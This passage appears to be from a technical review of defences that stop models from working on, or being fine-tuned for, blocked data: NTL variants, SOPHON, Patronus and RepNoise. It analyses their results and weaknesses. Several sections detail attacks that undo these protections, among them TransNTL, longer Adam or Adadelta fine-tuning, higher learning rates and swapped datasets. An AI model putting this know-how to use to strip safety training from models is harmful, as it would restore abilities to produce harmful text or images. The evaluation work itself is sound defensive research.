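The first term rewards a content description that predicts the label $y$, the second rewards a style description that predicts the domain $d$, and the third rewards a pair of descriptions from which the image $x$ can be rebuilt. The last two keep each description close to a standard normal distribution.

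In the second stage the encoders stay fixed, and the model for release, $f$, learns to copy their outputs. Let $g$ be the classifier that reads labels from content descriptions. For a permitted image $x_p$ and a blocked image $x_b$, the loss is

$$\lVert f(x_p) - g(c(x_p))\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x_b) - g(s(x_b))\rVert^2.$$

The model copies the output $g$ computes from the content on permitted images, but on blocked images it copies the output $g$ computes from a style description, which should contain almost no information about the label.

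In the source-only version, the blocked images are permitted images that have been strongly augmented, for example by blurring, sharpening or solarizing (inverting the bright pixels). Hong and colleagues used ten augmentations. A blurred camel is still a camel, so this version doesn't need the second network that the 2022 generator needed to check that the content had survived.

The table compares the two methods' accuracy on the blocked data over three runs each, with the standard deviation between runs. The last column shows H-NTL's accuracy with real blocked images.

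| Permitted to blocked | Image size | 2022 method, source-only | H-NTL, source-only | H-NTL, target-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-M to MNIST | 32 × 32 | 22.9 ± 2.4% | 13.4 ± 3.4% | 9.9 ± 0.6% |
| SVHN to SYN-D | 32 × 32 | 18.6 ± 1.6% | 10.7 ± 1.5% | 9.2 ± 1.4% |
| SYN-D to MNIST | 32 × 32 | 14.4 ± 3.7% | 10.5 ± 1.0% | 11.0 ± 0.8% |
| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 32 × 32 | 63.5 ± 0.8% | 52.7 ± 1.9% | 28.1 ± 4.8% |
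| CIFAR10 to STL10 | 64 × 64 | 47.2 ± 4.0% | 9.8 ± 1.1% | 9.6 ± 1.5% |
| VisDA, synthetic to real | 32 × 32 | 17.5 ± 1.5% | 9.3 ± 1.3% | 8.1 ± 0.7% |
| VisDA, synthetic to real | 64 × 64 | 18.4 ± 1.0% | 7.8 ± 0.4% | 8.2 ± 0.9% |
| Office-Home, product to clipart | 32 × 32 | 19.1 ± 0.5% | 14.4 ± 1.0% | 5.5 ± 1.0% |
| Office-Home, product to clipart | 64 × 64 | 27.0 ± 0.8% | 16.0 ± 2.6% | 6.7 ± 0.7% |

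The gain from SYN-D to MNIST is about the size of the spread between runs, so it may be noise. The gain on the smaller CIFAR10 photographs may not be an overall improvement, because accuracy on the permitted photographs was lower with H-NTL (76.3%) than with the 2022 method (83.1%). Most of the other gains are well outside the spread. The largest is on the 64 × 64 CIFAR10 photographs, where H-NTL did as well without STL10 images as with them.

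Much of that gain must come from the augmentations, because the 2022 training also reduced STL10 accuracy to chance when it used real STL10 images. On Office-Home the training matters too, because the 2022 method left accuracy at 22.3% even with real clipart.

Augmentation may have worked so well on STL10 because of how the images were resized. CIFAR10 photographs are 32 pixels wide and STL10 photographs are 96. Resizing both to 64 enlarges the CIFAR10 photographs and shrinks the STL10 ones, so the two sets probably differ in sharpness, which the augmentations also vary. At 32 × 32, the CIFAR10 photographs keep their original size, so the difference in sharpness should be smaller, and H-NTL left accuracy at 52.7%. If this explanation is right, the good result depended on augmentations that happened to resemble the difference between the two sets. A defender who has never seen the blocked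 data cannot check for such a match.

### Is statistical separation fragile?

Hong and colleagues argue that earlier methods are fragile because they push two sets of representations apart without accounting for what the differences mean. Suppose a wildlife park wants a classifier that works on its own pictures of camels and sheep but fails on a zoo's. A purely statistical method might teach the classifier to associate desert with camels and grass with sheep. The classifier would fail on the zoo's pictures, as intended, but it would also fail on a wild camel standing on grass.

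They built a small version of this with zeros and ones. In the permitted MNIST images, the zeros were red and the ones were green. The blocked USPS digits kept their original appearance. The 2022 method and H-NTL, both trained with the USPS images, scored 100% on the coloured digits and about 50% on USPS, which is chance level. They then turned the MNIST test digits white. The 2022 method fell to 49.2%, while H-NTL still scored 97.2%.

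This is good evidence that the 2022 method had learned the colours. It is weaker evidence that the non-transferable training was the cause, because the comparison includes no ordinary classifier, which might have learned them too. The white MNIST digits also look more like the blocked digits than the coloured ones do. In this result, the model wrongly rejects permitted data. Hong and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit the same weakness, but to unlock USPS by colouring the digits, they would first have to know which were zeros.

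NTLBench, the benchmark in the 2025 survey by Hong and colleagues, gives a harder test of fragility. It includes an attack called TransNTL, which exploits the fact that non-transferable models often fail on slightly altered permitted images. The attacker alters some permitted images and fine-tunes the model to give the same answers on them as on the originals. This needs no blocked data at all. With a tenth of the CIFAR10 training images, TransNTL raised accuracy on STL10 as follows:

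| Method | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | 9.9% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.6% | 61.0% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 60.6% |
| H-NTL | 9.9% | 63.7% |

An ordinary model scored 65.7%, so the attack undid nearly all of H-NTL's block. Separating content from style did not help here. A lack of labels does not hinder attackers much either. With unlabelled STL10 images, one adaptation method raised CUTI-domain's accuracy from 10.7% to 63.8%.

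The main results of NTLBench all come from models trained with samples of the blocked domain, so they do not measure how well source-only versions block data the defender lacked or how well they withstand attack. Source-only H-NTL is probably especially vulnerable to TransNTL, because the attack trains the model to succeed on the altered permitted images that H-NTL trained it to fail on.

NTLBench also gives reason for caution about the figures for CUPI-domain. In the benchmark, which used an older type of network and small images, CUPI-domain reduced accuracy on the permitted Office-Home images from 66.4% to 11.6%, even though it was trained with real blocked images. The corresponding drop in accuracy in the original paper was 0.13 points.

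### The worst case within a set distance

Any collection of generated or augmented images leaves gaps. DSO is meant to close them by training against a set of distributions. According to the 2025 survey, it uses deliberately wrong labels and minimizes the worst-case error over an "uncertainty set" around the permitted distribution.

An uncertainty set usually contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of a central one. With $P$ for the permitted distribution and $D$ for the chosen measure of distance,

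$$\mathcal{U} = \{Q : D(Q,P) \le \rho\}.$$

If the classes are numbered and each wrong label is the next number up, the objective has roughly this form:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda \max_{Q\in\,\mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y+1)\big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the distribution on which the model is furthest from giving the assigned wrong answers. The outer minimization then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the model's outputs closer to those answers, while keeping it accurate on $P$. If the training succeeded, the model would fail on every distribution in the set, including those for which nobody had generated images.

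Taken literally, though, the objective has two conflicting terms. $P$ is at distance zero from itself, so it belongs to the set, and the inner maximization is likely to select it because the model gives the most correct answers there. The first term then rewards correct labels on the same images for which the second rewards wrong ones. Excluding only $P$ would not solve this, because by the total variation bound a model must do nearly as well on distributions very close to $P$. A practical version has to exclude those nearby distributions too, or give the second term a small weight.

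The choice of distance also determines what counts as "unseen" data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite if $Q$ includes images that $P$ never produces, so a set based on it contains only the permitted images in different proportions and doesn't cover images from a new camera. A distance based on how much each image has to change would allow new images, but the defender must still decide how much change to cover.

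### Wrong answers that give away the right ones

According to the survey, training towards a fixed wrong label tends to be more stable than maximizing the error. But accuracy figures don't show whether a misuser could reverse the wrong labels. If a digit reader called every blocked 3 a 4 and every blocked 7 an 8, its accuracy on those digits would be zero, yet a misuser could recover every correct answer by subtracting one.

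Something similar happens with only two classes, even if nobody chooses the wrong labels. *Say No to Freeloader* tested CUPI-domain on detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays from two collections. Ordinary models averaged 66.7% accuracy on the collection they had not trained on. Source-only CUPI-domain lowered this by 45.3 points, compared with 42.2 for CUTI-domain and 37.5 for the 2022 method, and the researchers count the largest drop as the strongest protection.

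That leaves an accuracy of about 21%. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who reversed every one would be right about 79% of the time, which makes the protected model more useful on the blocked X-rays than the ordinary one. Someone with a few labelled X-rays would quickly notice that reversing the answers works. The best result for a model that should fail is therefore chance, which is 50% here, and accuracy far below that can make the protection worse.

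### Starting from the finished model

A company may want to restrict a model after its training data is no longer available, perhaps for privacy reasons. In *MAP*, Peng, Qu and colleagues (2024) leave the trained weights unchanged and learn a mask that switches some of them off. They assume that some weights matter mainly for particular domains, so switching off the right ones should block a domain without much damage elsewhere.

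In the version without any data, generators first produce imitations of the permitted images, using the trained model as a guide. Another generator then restyles these imitations to create the substitutes. Let $u_i$ be the representation of an imitation image and $v_i$ that of its restyled copy. The restyling generator minimizes an estimate of their mutual information, which is how much one reveals about the other:

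$$L_{MI} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\big(\log q(v_i\mid u_i) - \log q(v_k\mid u_i)\big).$$

Here $q$ is a model that predicts a copy from an original. The first term measures how well $u_i$ predicts its own copy, and the second measures how well it predicts the copy of image $k$. The formula averages the difference over all pairs of the $N$ images, and the result is large when each copy closely resembles its original. Reducing it should make the styles differ more, but could also erase the content. A second loss therefore keeps the average representation of each class close to that of the originals. The generator also reuses the technique of freezing part of the network to vary the direction.

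The results on digits were modest. Average accuracy on blocked collections fell from 61.8% to 45.7%, and accuracy on permitted ones fell by 5.4 points. With MNIST permitted, the mask cut accuracy on MNIST-M from 67.5% to 14.7% but left accuracy at 72.0% on USPS. With SVHN permitted, the model lost more accuracy on SVHN itself (15.2 points) than on the blocked collections (9.7 points on average). Peng and colleagues still count this as protection because the loss on the blocked data was slightly larger in relative terms.

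They compared this version with no other method, so the effect of the mutual-information term is unclear. They also did not test the generator with real permitted images, which the other source-only methods assume are available. In a related experiment, the defender had unlabelled blocked digits but only imitations of the permitted ones. The 2022 method lost 66.5 points on the permitted collections and CUTI-domain lost 84.7, which made the models useless, while MAP lost 8.7. Doing without real permitted data seems hard, at least for methods that retrain all the weights.

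### Misuse in the permitted style

If a block depends on style, a misuser can try to copy the permitted style. The CUPI-domain researchers tested this with CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one collection into the look of another. On translated images, source-only CUPI-domain models averaged 21.1% accuracy and the 2022 method averaged 24.1%. For MNIST, the figures were 38.0% and 52.2%. The block mostly held, but it was weaker than on untranslated digits. How much weaker is unclear, because the researchers do not report an ordinary model's accuracy on the translated images, some of which the translation may have spoiled.

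Misuse data may also have the permitted style from the start. For example, someone might take a model that sorts vehicles in pictures from a street camera and use it to recognize people in pictures from the same camera. Only the content is new. None of these methods trains the model to fail on such data. H-NTL's augmentations change the style and deliberately preserve the content, and CUTI-domain also treats style as the difference between domains. Both train the model to keep extracting useful features from images in the permitted style. The misuser would have to replace the top layer, but the layers below might work well for the new task.

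The experiments do not show how well these methods would block misuse, because all five, like the 2022 one, assume that both domains share their labels. The closest evidence comes from Office-Home, where the model permitted to work on real-world photographs still worked almost normally on product pictures. Those two are probably the most alike of the dataset's four styles. Varying style makes sense when a company wants to stop customers from using its model with a different scanner, but dangerous uses more often differ from harmless ones in content.

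### Text

Blurring and solarizing have no obvious counterpart in text. Changing the words of a review can change its meaning, so a defender cannot be sure of changing only its style. Of the eleven methods in the survey's overview, only Zeng and Lu's UNTL, which trains on unlabelled blocked texts, was designed for text.

Zeng and Lu tested every pairing of their domains on a task with three possible labels. Accuracy on the blocked domain ended between 32.6% and 40.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The 2022 method, which had access to the labels, reduced accuracy only slightly further.

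CUPI-domain also works on text when the defender has labelled examples from the blocked domain. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, it lowered accuracy on the blocked product categories by an average of 42.5 points, or 70%. The researchers describe this as weaker than their image results, where drops were often above 80%. But the remaining accuracy was about 18%, and guessing among five labels gives 20%, so there was nothing more to remove. In both experiments, the model failed on the kind of text that the defender had collected, but neither experiment tested it on a kind missing from the defender's data.

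## SOPHON: proxy and attack data drawn from the same datasets

The source-only methods train a model to fail on blocked data as released, but they don't account for someone later fine-tuning it on that data. *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes this fine-tuning in the training. The defender repeatedly simulates the attack on copies of the model and adjusts the original so that the simulated attacks work poorly. To run these simulations, the defender has to decide which misuse to block and collect examples of it.

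### Rehearsing the attack

Let $f_\theta$ be the model with weights $\theta$, and let $\phi$ be a fine-tuning strategy from a collection $\Phi$ that a misuser might choose from. With $D_b$ for the blocked data, $D_p$ for the permitted data and $L$ for the model's error, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi,\;x\sim D_b}\big[L(\phi(f_\theta)(x))\big] \;+\; \mu\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p}\big[L(f_\theta(x))\big].$$

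The first term rewards error on blocked data after fine-tuning. The second rewards accuracy on permitted data before fine-tuning, and $\mu$ sets the balance between them. If $\phi$ leaves the model unchanged, the first term rewards only the released model's error on blocked data, so Deng and colleagues treat NTL as a special case.

No formula gives the outcome of fine-tuning, so the method estimates it by running short attacks. Each round of training has five steps:

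1. Sample a strategy. It keeps the whole model or replaces the last layer with random weights, and it uses a learning rate between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-2}$ and a batch size between 50 and 250.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on proxy data for 50 steps.
3. After every step, measure the copy's error on other proxy samples, and add up these errors.
4. Change the original model's weights in a direction that should increase the total.
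5. Train the original on a batch of permitted data to repair the damage.

Because the total includes every step, the model has to resist learning early on as well as be inaccurate at the end. Deng and colleagues ran 800 rounds, each with one rehearsal on each of three GPUs, for about 2,400 short attacks.

Doing step 4 exactly would take a lot of computation, because the defender would have to trace the original weights' influence on the result through all 50 updates. The researchers instead use a shortcut from model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique that also rehearses fine-tuning, but to find weights that learn new tasks quickly. With this shortcut, the defender works out which change would make the fine-tuned copy worse and applies that change to the original. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the method less accurate.

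### Twenty epochs on CIFAR-10

In the main experiment, the permitted data was ImageNette, ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet such as churches and golf balls. The blocked data was CIFAR-10. The two datasets have different labels, unlike the domains in the source-only experiments, so even the unprotected model scored only 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after different numbers of epochs (passes through the attacker's data). Except in the last column, the attacker updates all the weights.

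| Starting model | ImageNette accuracy at release | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 20 epochs, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | – | 49.1% | 59.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 42.8% | 78.5% | 84.8% | 44.5% |
| NTL | 90.2% | 11.7% | 72.5% | 84.4% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 10.4% |

Deng and colleagues also tried an attack that randomizes the last layer and then trains all the layers. It reached 85.1% on the unprotected model, 86.7% on the NTL model and 13.3% on the SOPHON model. Across all three attacks, the SOPHON model ended between 10.4% and 15.2%, far below what the attacker could get by training a new model from scratch.

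The NTL model had been trained to fail on CIFAR-10 images. It still looked protected after one epoch of attack, but four epochs later the block was gone. When the attacker trained only the last layer, the NTL model did better than the unprotected one, perhaps because it had already been trained on CIFAR-10 images and the unprotected model had not. NTL held up better in the 2025 benchmark by Hong and colleagues, but there the attacker had only a tenth of the blocked training data.

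### Fifty epochs

Those SOPHON results depend heavily on the attacker's optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. The main attack used Momentum. Deng and colleagues also tried three optimizers that adjust the step size for each weight separately, and continued those runs for another 30 epochs when they saw accuracy rising.

| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 10 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
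|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.2% | 10.6% | – |
| Adagrad | 64.2% | 84.6% | 9.9% | 22.2% | 49.8% |
| Adadelta | 64.4% | 87.3% | 17.6% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Adam | 63.5% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 50.2% | 75.6% |

The attacker reached 90% of an unprotected model's accuracy with Adadelta and 84% with Adam. The Adagrad runs had a standard deviation of 32 points, so the block probably failed in some of them and worked in others.

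The length of the attack is a likelier explanation than the use of Adam, a common optimizer that the defender used in every rehearsal. Each rehearsal lasted 50 steps, while 50 epochs is about 12,500 steps. After ten epochs with Adam, the model was still guessing at random, so anyone who had stopped there would have reported a complete block.

Deng and colleagues calculate that the attacker needs about ten times as many epochs as training from scratch, 40 to 50 instead of three or four. With Adam and Adadelta, the resulting accuracy is 12 to 14 points higher than training from scratch gives. Under Deng and colleagues' definition, an attacker who beats training from scratch but not an unprotected model has partly succeeded. In Rosati and colleagues' terms, this is weak resistance. The extra training would not be much of an obstacle for an image classifier this small.

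### New images from a familiar collection

Deng and colleagues split the training set of each blocked dataset in half, giving one half to the defender and the other to the attacker. SOPHON's defender therefore never trains on the attacker's images, but both halves share the same classes, image size and collection method.

The split may also have been incomplete. The paper describes 20 epochs as 5,000 steps with batches of 200 images, which makes 50,000 images per epoch, the size of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Either an "epoch" means two passes through the attacker's half, or the attack included images that the defender had used.

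Most of SOPHON's generalization tests vary how the attacker trains, using five optimizers, five learning rates, five batch sizes and three ways of treating the last layer. Another set repeats the experiment with five model architectures. The researchers also blocked five classification datasets, but the appendix indicates that this did not test generalization to new data.

| Blocked dataset | ImageNette accuracy of the protected model | From scratch | Unprotected, fine-tuned | SOPHON, fine-tuned |
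|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 97.6% | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL-10 | 97.4% | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | 97.6% | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | 97.8% | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |

Before any attack, the unprotected model scores 99.6% on ImageNette in every row, but the protected models have four different scores. A single protected model would have only one score, so Deng and colleagues must have trained at least four, presumably one for each dataset. The results therefore show that the method works on several kinds of image when the defender has samples of the right kind. They don't show what happens if a misuser takes the model that blocks CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes it on SVHN. The reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper also said it was unclear how the results would generalize to untested domains.

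The test would be easy to run, since all the models and datasets were already available. STL-10 would be a good first choice, because its classes are nearly the same as CIFAR-10's but its photographs come from a different source. CINIC-10 would be less informative, because it contains the CIFAR-10 images.

Accuracy stayed at 19.6% on SVHN throughout the attack and at 11.3% on MNIST for most of it. Those are the shares of the digit 1 in the two test sets, so the models were probably answering "1" to every image. SOPHON tries to trap the model in a state where small weight changes don't improve its performance, and this looks like such a state. But the gradients depend on the data, so changes that don't help on one dataset may help on another.

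The MNIST row also shows a limit of any such defence. Someone who wants to read digits can train a new model from scratch to 98.4%, so blocking the pre-trained one lowers their accuracy by 0.6 points.

### Blocking a task or blocking its inputs

The defender also has to choose how to measure failure, and this choice affects what the model blocks. A classifier normally learns by minimizing cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. Maximizing cross-entropy would make it fail, but the gradient on the correct label's score has size $1-p$, so it grows as the model gets worse, from 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. In trials, this training often diverged or produced invalid numbers.

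Deng and colleagues replaced it with two losses whose gradients fade as the model approaches the intended failure. One is inverse cross-entropy,

$$L_{ICE} = -\log(1-p).$$

Minimizing it drives $p$ towards zero, and the gradient on the correct label's score has size $p$, so the push dies away. The other measures how far the model's output is from an even spread over all $C$ labels:

$$L_{KLU} = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\log(C\,p_j).$$

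It reaches its minimum when every label gets probability $1/C$. The researchers used these losses more than 200 times without seeing unstable training.

Inverse cross-entropy needs the correct label for each image, while the second loss, divergence from uniform, needs only the image. Suppose the defender wants to stop people from inferring race from photographs of faces. Deng and colleagues argue that inverse cross-entropy with race labels makes the model bad at that task but still able to learn others from the same photographs, such as identifying gender. Divergence from uniform would suppress every classification task on faces, so the blocked domain would be a kind of input rather than a single task.

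Blocking the inputs would also hurt honest users, such as someone who wants to sort portraits by whether the eyes are open. Blocking only the task avoids this, but the defender then has to anticipate the misuser's labels as well as the images. Someone who sorts the same faces by nationality is training on a task the defender never prepared for, although it may reveal much the same information.

The argument comes from the formulas, and the experiments compare the two losses only for stability. Divergence from uniform may not block every task. The rehearsed attacker must fine-tune on some labelled task, so the defender measures failure only after fine-tuning of that kind, and a different task would change the weights differently. Inverse cross-entropy may not spare other tasks, since a network uses many of the same features to recognize race and gender. To find out, someone could protect a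 model against one set of labels for a collection of faces and then fine-tune it on another set.

*Learning to Obstruct Few-Shot Image Classification over Restricted Classes* (2024) has a measure that would suit such a test. It divides the accuracy a defence removes from restricted classes by the accuracy it removes from the others. A ratio near 1 would mean that the defence reduces accuracy about equally on both.

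Inverse cross-entropy may also leave useful information in the model, as CUPI-domain did with the chest X-rays. In attacks with very low learning rates, the protected model scored about 1% on CIFAR-10, far below the 10% expected from guessing.

For image generators, Deng and colleagues used a third loss. A diffusion model makes pictures by predicting the noise in an image and removing it, and the defender uses this loss to train the model to predict zero noise on blocked images. They protected a generator trained on small photographs against learning to make faces. Over 20 epochs of fine-tuning on half of a celebrity dataset, its prediction error dropped from 0.990 to 0.705 and was still falling, compared with 0.479 for a generator trained from scratch.

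### Later tests

SOPHON did much worse in the 2025 benchmark. Hong and colleagues used it to permit CIFAR10 and block STL10, then ran the same fine-tuning attacks as on the other methods. Accuracy on STL10 rose from 24.8% to 72.9%, above the 65.7% of an ordinary model that had never trained on STL10. Accuracy on CIFAR10 barely changed, so the attacker had one model that worked on both. SOPHON was the only one of the five methods in the benchmark designed to resist fine-tuning on blocked data, but after the attacks it had the highest accuracy on that data.

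The test may have been unfair to SOPHON. Before the attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was already only 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model, and its block on STL10 was incomplete. CIFAR-10 and STL10 show the same kinds of object, so steps 4 and 5 of the training work against each other much more than they do with ImageNette and CIFAR-10. Hong and colleagues also chose each method's settings by a score that combines accuracy on permitted data with error on blocked data. If they computed this score before any attack, as seems likely, it did not measure resistance to fine-tuning. The type of network is probably not the main reason for SOPHON's result, because Deng and colleagues had tried a similar one and kept accuracy after fine-tuning down to 18.0%. In any case, the attack data again came from the same dataset that the defender had used.

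*Patronus*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applies rehearsed fine-tuning to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The defender used pornographic images from one collection, and in the main attack the misuser fine-tuned on 200 captioned images from another. The researchers then measured how well the generated pictures matched sexual prompts, on a scale where a black image scores about 15. The score of the model protected by Patronus stayed around 17.5 through 500 steps of fine-tuning, while the scores of models with two earlier defences rose above 32 within ten steps.

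This is better evidence than a split dataset can give, though both collections consist of sexually explicit images. The researchers also covered other categories, such as weapons, but they trained the defence on those too. The protection is also limited, as the model began to produce occasional unsafe pictures with more than 2,000 images and 500 steps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, attacking four other defences with independently collected data.

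*Probe-Me-Not* (2024) includes a version that uses no proxy, for a defender with no samples of the prohibited domain. However, it addresses a weaker attack, in which the misuser leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on the model's outputs.

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* describes a defence against full fine-tuning. The developers choose 70% of a language model's weights early in training, train only those, and keep the list secret. Fine-tuning the released model without the list also changes the untrained weights, which disturbs what the model has learned. The researchers fine-tuned a protected model with about a billion weights on a standard set of language tasks, none of which was used in the defence. It scored lower than an ordinary model on every task, by 2 to 16 points and by 9 on average. The effect carried over to unfamiliar data, but it was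 far weaker than SOPHON's effect on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs with Momentum. Fine-tuning still raised the protected model's score at judging whether film reviews are positive from 51% to 76%.

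## RepNoise: a language model defence tested on an unrelated harmful dataset

The SOPHON experiments did not test a model protected with one dataset against an attack using another. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on a language model in *Representation Noising*. Their defence, RepNoise, kept working when the attacker used new samples or new categories of harm from the defender's own dataset, but mostly failed when the attacker used a different dataset.

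### Turning harmful representations into noise

Safety training often suppresses a model's harmful abilities without removing them, so fine-tuning can quickly restore them. RepNoise tries to remove the abilities themselves. A language model builds a representation of a text layer by layer and uses it to predict the next word. If the representations of harmful text looked like random numbers, they would carry no information about the text, and the model could not use them to continue it.

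The defender needs pairs of answers to the same harmful question, one harmful and one a refusal. Training minimizes

$$L = L_{safe} + \alpha\,L_{noise} - \beta\,\log L_{harm}.$$

$L_{safe}$ is the model's error in predicting the refusals, and it keeps the model's harmless behaviour intact. $L_{noise}$ is the MMD between the representations of harmful answers and random noise, averaged over all layers. RepNoise uses MMD to pull harmful representations towards noise, whereas the 2022 image method used it to push two domains apart. Training increases $L_{harm}$, the error in predicting the harmful answers. The logarithm stops this term from dominating the others.

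The defence did little damage to ordinary uses. The protected model scored within two points of the original on seven standard benchmarks and learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did. However, harmless training can weaken the protection. After the model learned one of those tasks from a collection of news reports, an attack that previously produced a harmfulness score of 0.08 produced a score of 0.27.

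### Two kinds of harmful text

BeaverTails contains about 334,000 pairs of questions and answers that crowdworkers labelled as safe or unsafe. The unsafe pairs fall into 14 categories, such as animal abuse and violent crime. Rosati and colleagues took unsafe questions with unsafe answers and had Llama-2-7b-chat write a refusal for each question. This gave them 18,106 pairs, and they used 10,000 for the main defence. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 with a classifier they had trained on BeaverTails.

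DecodingTrust is a broader benchmark of language models' trustworthiness. Rosati and colleagues used the part in which a model has to continue a snippet of toxic text, often with swearing and insults. They had only 351 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. Perspective API, a tool for moderating online comments, scored the toxicity of the model's continuations, also from 0 to 1.

### New samples and new categories

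In the main experiment, the defender had the same samples as the attacker, which Rosati and colleagues describe as the best case for the defence. They then tried two harder versions. In one, they split 10,000 BeaverTails samples at random between the defender and the attacker. In the other, they withheld categories of harm from the defender and attacked with 1,000 samples from a withheld category.

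The table gives the range of harmfulness scores after attacks at three learning rates. The unattacked model scored 0.05.

| Attacker's data | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's own samples | 0.47–0.74 | 0.08–0.13 |
| New samples, all categories | 0.35–0.76 | 0.08–0.12 |
| Withheld: crime | 0.49–0.77 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Withheld: privacy | 0.51–0.75 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Withheld: toxic content | 0.40–0.80 | 0.06–0.12 |
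| Withheld: violence | 0.52–0.75 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Withheld: sexually explicit content | 0.53–0.81 | 0.00–0.01 |

Withholding a category made almost no difference, so the defence did not simply memorize the attacker's samples or learn a list of forbidden subjects. But the withheld categories still had a lot in common with the rest of BeaverTails, including the question format and the model that wrote the harmful answers. Rosati and colleagues therefore count these attacks as "in-distribution".

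The defender also needed many samples. In another set of tests, where the attacker's samples again differed from the defender's, a defence built from 1,000 pairs scored between 0.28 and 0.73 after six attacks, only moderately better than no defence. With 2,500 pairs, five of the six scores were 0.12 or lower, but the strongest attack still reached 0.68. With 5,000 pairs, that attack scored 0.00, while a weaker one scored 0.4, which may be a misprint for 0.04.

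Some of the lowest scores may come from models that could no longer write fluent text. In a separate set of attacks, the researchers marked several scores of 0.00 as such cases. Losing fluency still frustrates an attacker, but it is different from continuing to refuse.

A larger worry is that nearly all the results come from one random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Under the strongest attack, RepNoise scored 0.11 with that seed and 0.75 with another. Rosati and colleagues also found that raising the learning rate to $3\times10^{-4}$ defeated the defence, with a score of 0.74. RepNoise did withstand a new category of harm in these tests.

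### Changing the dataset

Rosati and colleagues also ran the harder test proposed in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They used toxic text for the defence and harmful questions and answers for the attack, then swapped the two. The BeaverTails classifier scored the BeaverTails attacks and Perspective API scored the DecodingTrust attacks, so the scores below are comparable only within each attack dataset.

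| Attack data | Learning rate of the attack | No defence | Defence trained on BeaverTails | Defence trained on DecodingTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Before the attack | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| BeaverTails | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| BeaverTails | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| BeaverTails | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| DecodingTrust | Before the attack | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
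| DecodingTrust | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| DecodingTrust | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| DecodingTrust | $8\times10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The defence trained on toxic text gave some protection against harmful questions and answers. At the lowest learning rate, it kept the score at 0.05, lower than the defence trained on BeaverTails did. But the protection weakened as the learning rate rose. It lowered the score by 0.30 at the middle rate, about half as much as the BeaverTails defence did, and by only 0.10 at the highest rate.

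The BeaverTails defence gave hardly any protection against DecodingTrust. It made the weakest attack more effective, raising the toxicity score from 0.40 to 0.63. At the two higher rates, it reduced the score slightly, by 0.09 and 0.03.

RepNoise blocked toxic content when it was a withheld BeaverTails category but not when it was a DecodingTrust continuation. The subject was similar in both cases, so the format and source of the text probably matter more than what it is about.

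Rosati and colleagues also tried a smaller change, attacking with HEX-PHI, a set of 330 harmful questions in 11 categories, most of them similar to those in BeaverTails. They generated the harmful answers with a Llama model they had already fine-tuned on BeaverTails, so the style of the answers was probably familiar too. Even so, an attack with 100 of these samples raised the score of a model defended with BeaverTails to 0.74.

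The same attack with 100 BeaverTails samples reached only 0.06. This contrast may exaggerate the effect of changing the dataset, because 100 BeaverTails samples may be too few for a strong attack. In another trial, they raised the undefended model's score only from 0.04 to 0.06. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI samples to the defence gives a better comparison, and the HEX-PHI attack then scored 0.01. RepNoise could block this data once the defender had samples of it, although the extra defensive training also used a learning rate 15 times higher than before.

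### Why one direction worked better

Rosati and colleagues do not explain the asymmetry between the two datasets. BeaverTails is much larger and covers more kinds of harm, so one might have expected it to give broader protection. The explanations below are inferences from their set-up.

The two defences used very different settings. For BeaverTails, the researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.001 and trained for one epoch. For DecodingTrust, they set $\alpha$ to 2 and $\beta$ to 4 and trained for four epochs. The paper's formula and pseudocode assign $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to opposite terms, so it is unclear which term had 4,000 times as much weight in the DecodingTrust defence as in the BeaverTails one. Either way, the settings rather than the datasets may have caused the asymmetry.

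Chance may also have played a part, particularly in the result where the BeaverTails defence appears to do harm. The undefended model's toxicity score rose from 0.40 to 0.74 when the learning rate doubled. In that range, a small change in how fast a model learns could produce a large change in its score. Running both defences with the same settings and several seeds would show whether the asymmetry is real.

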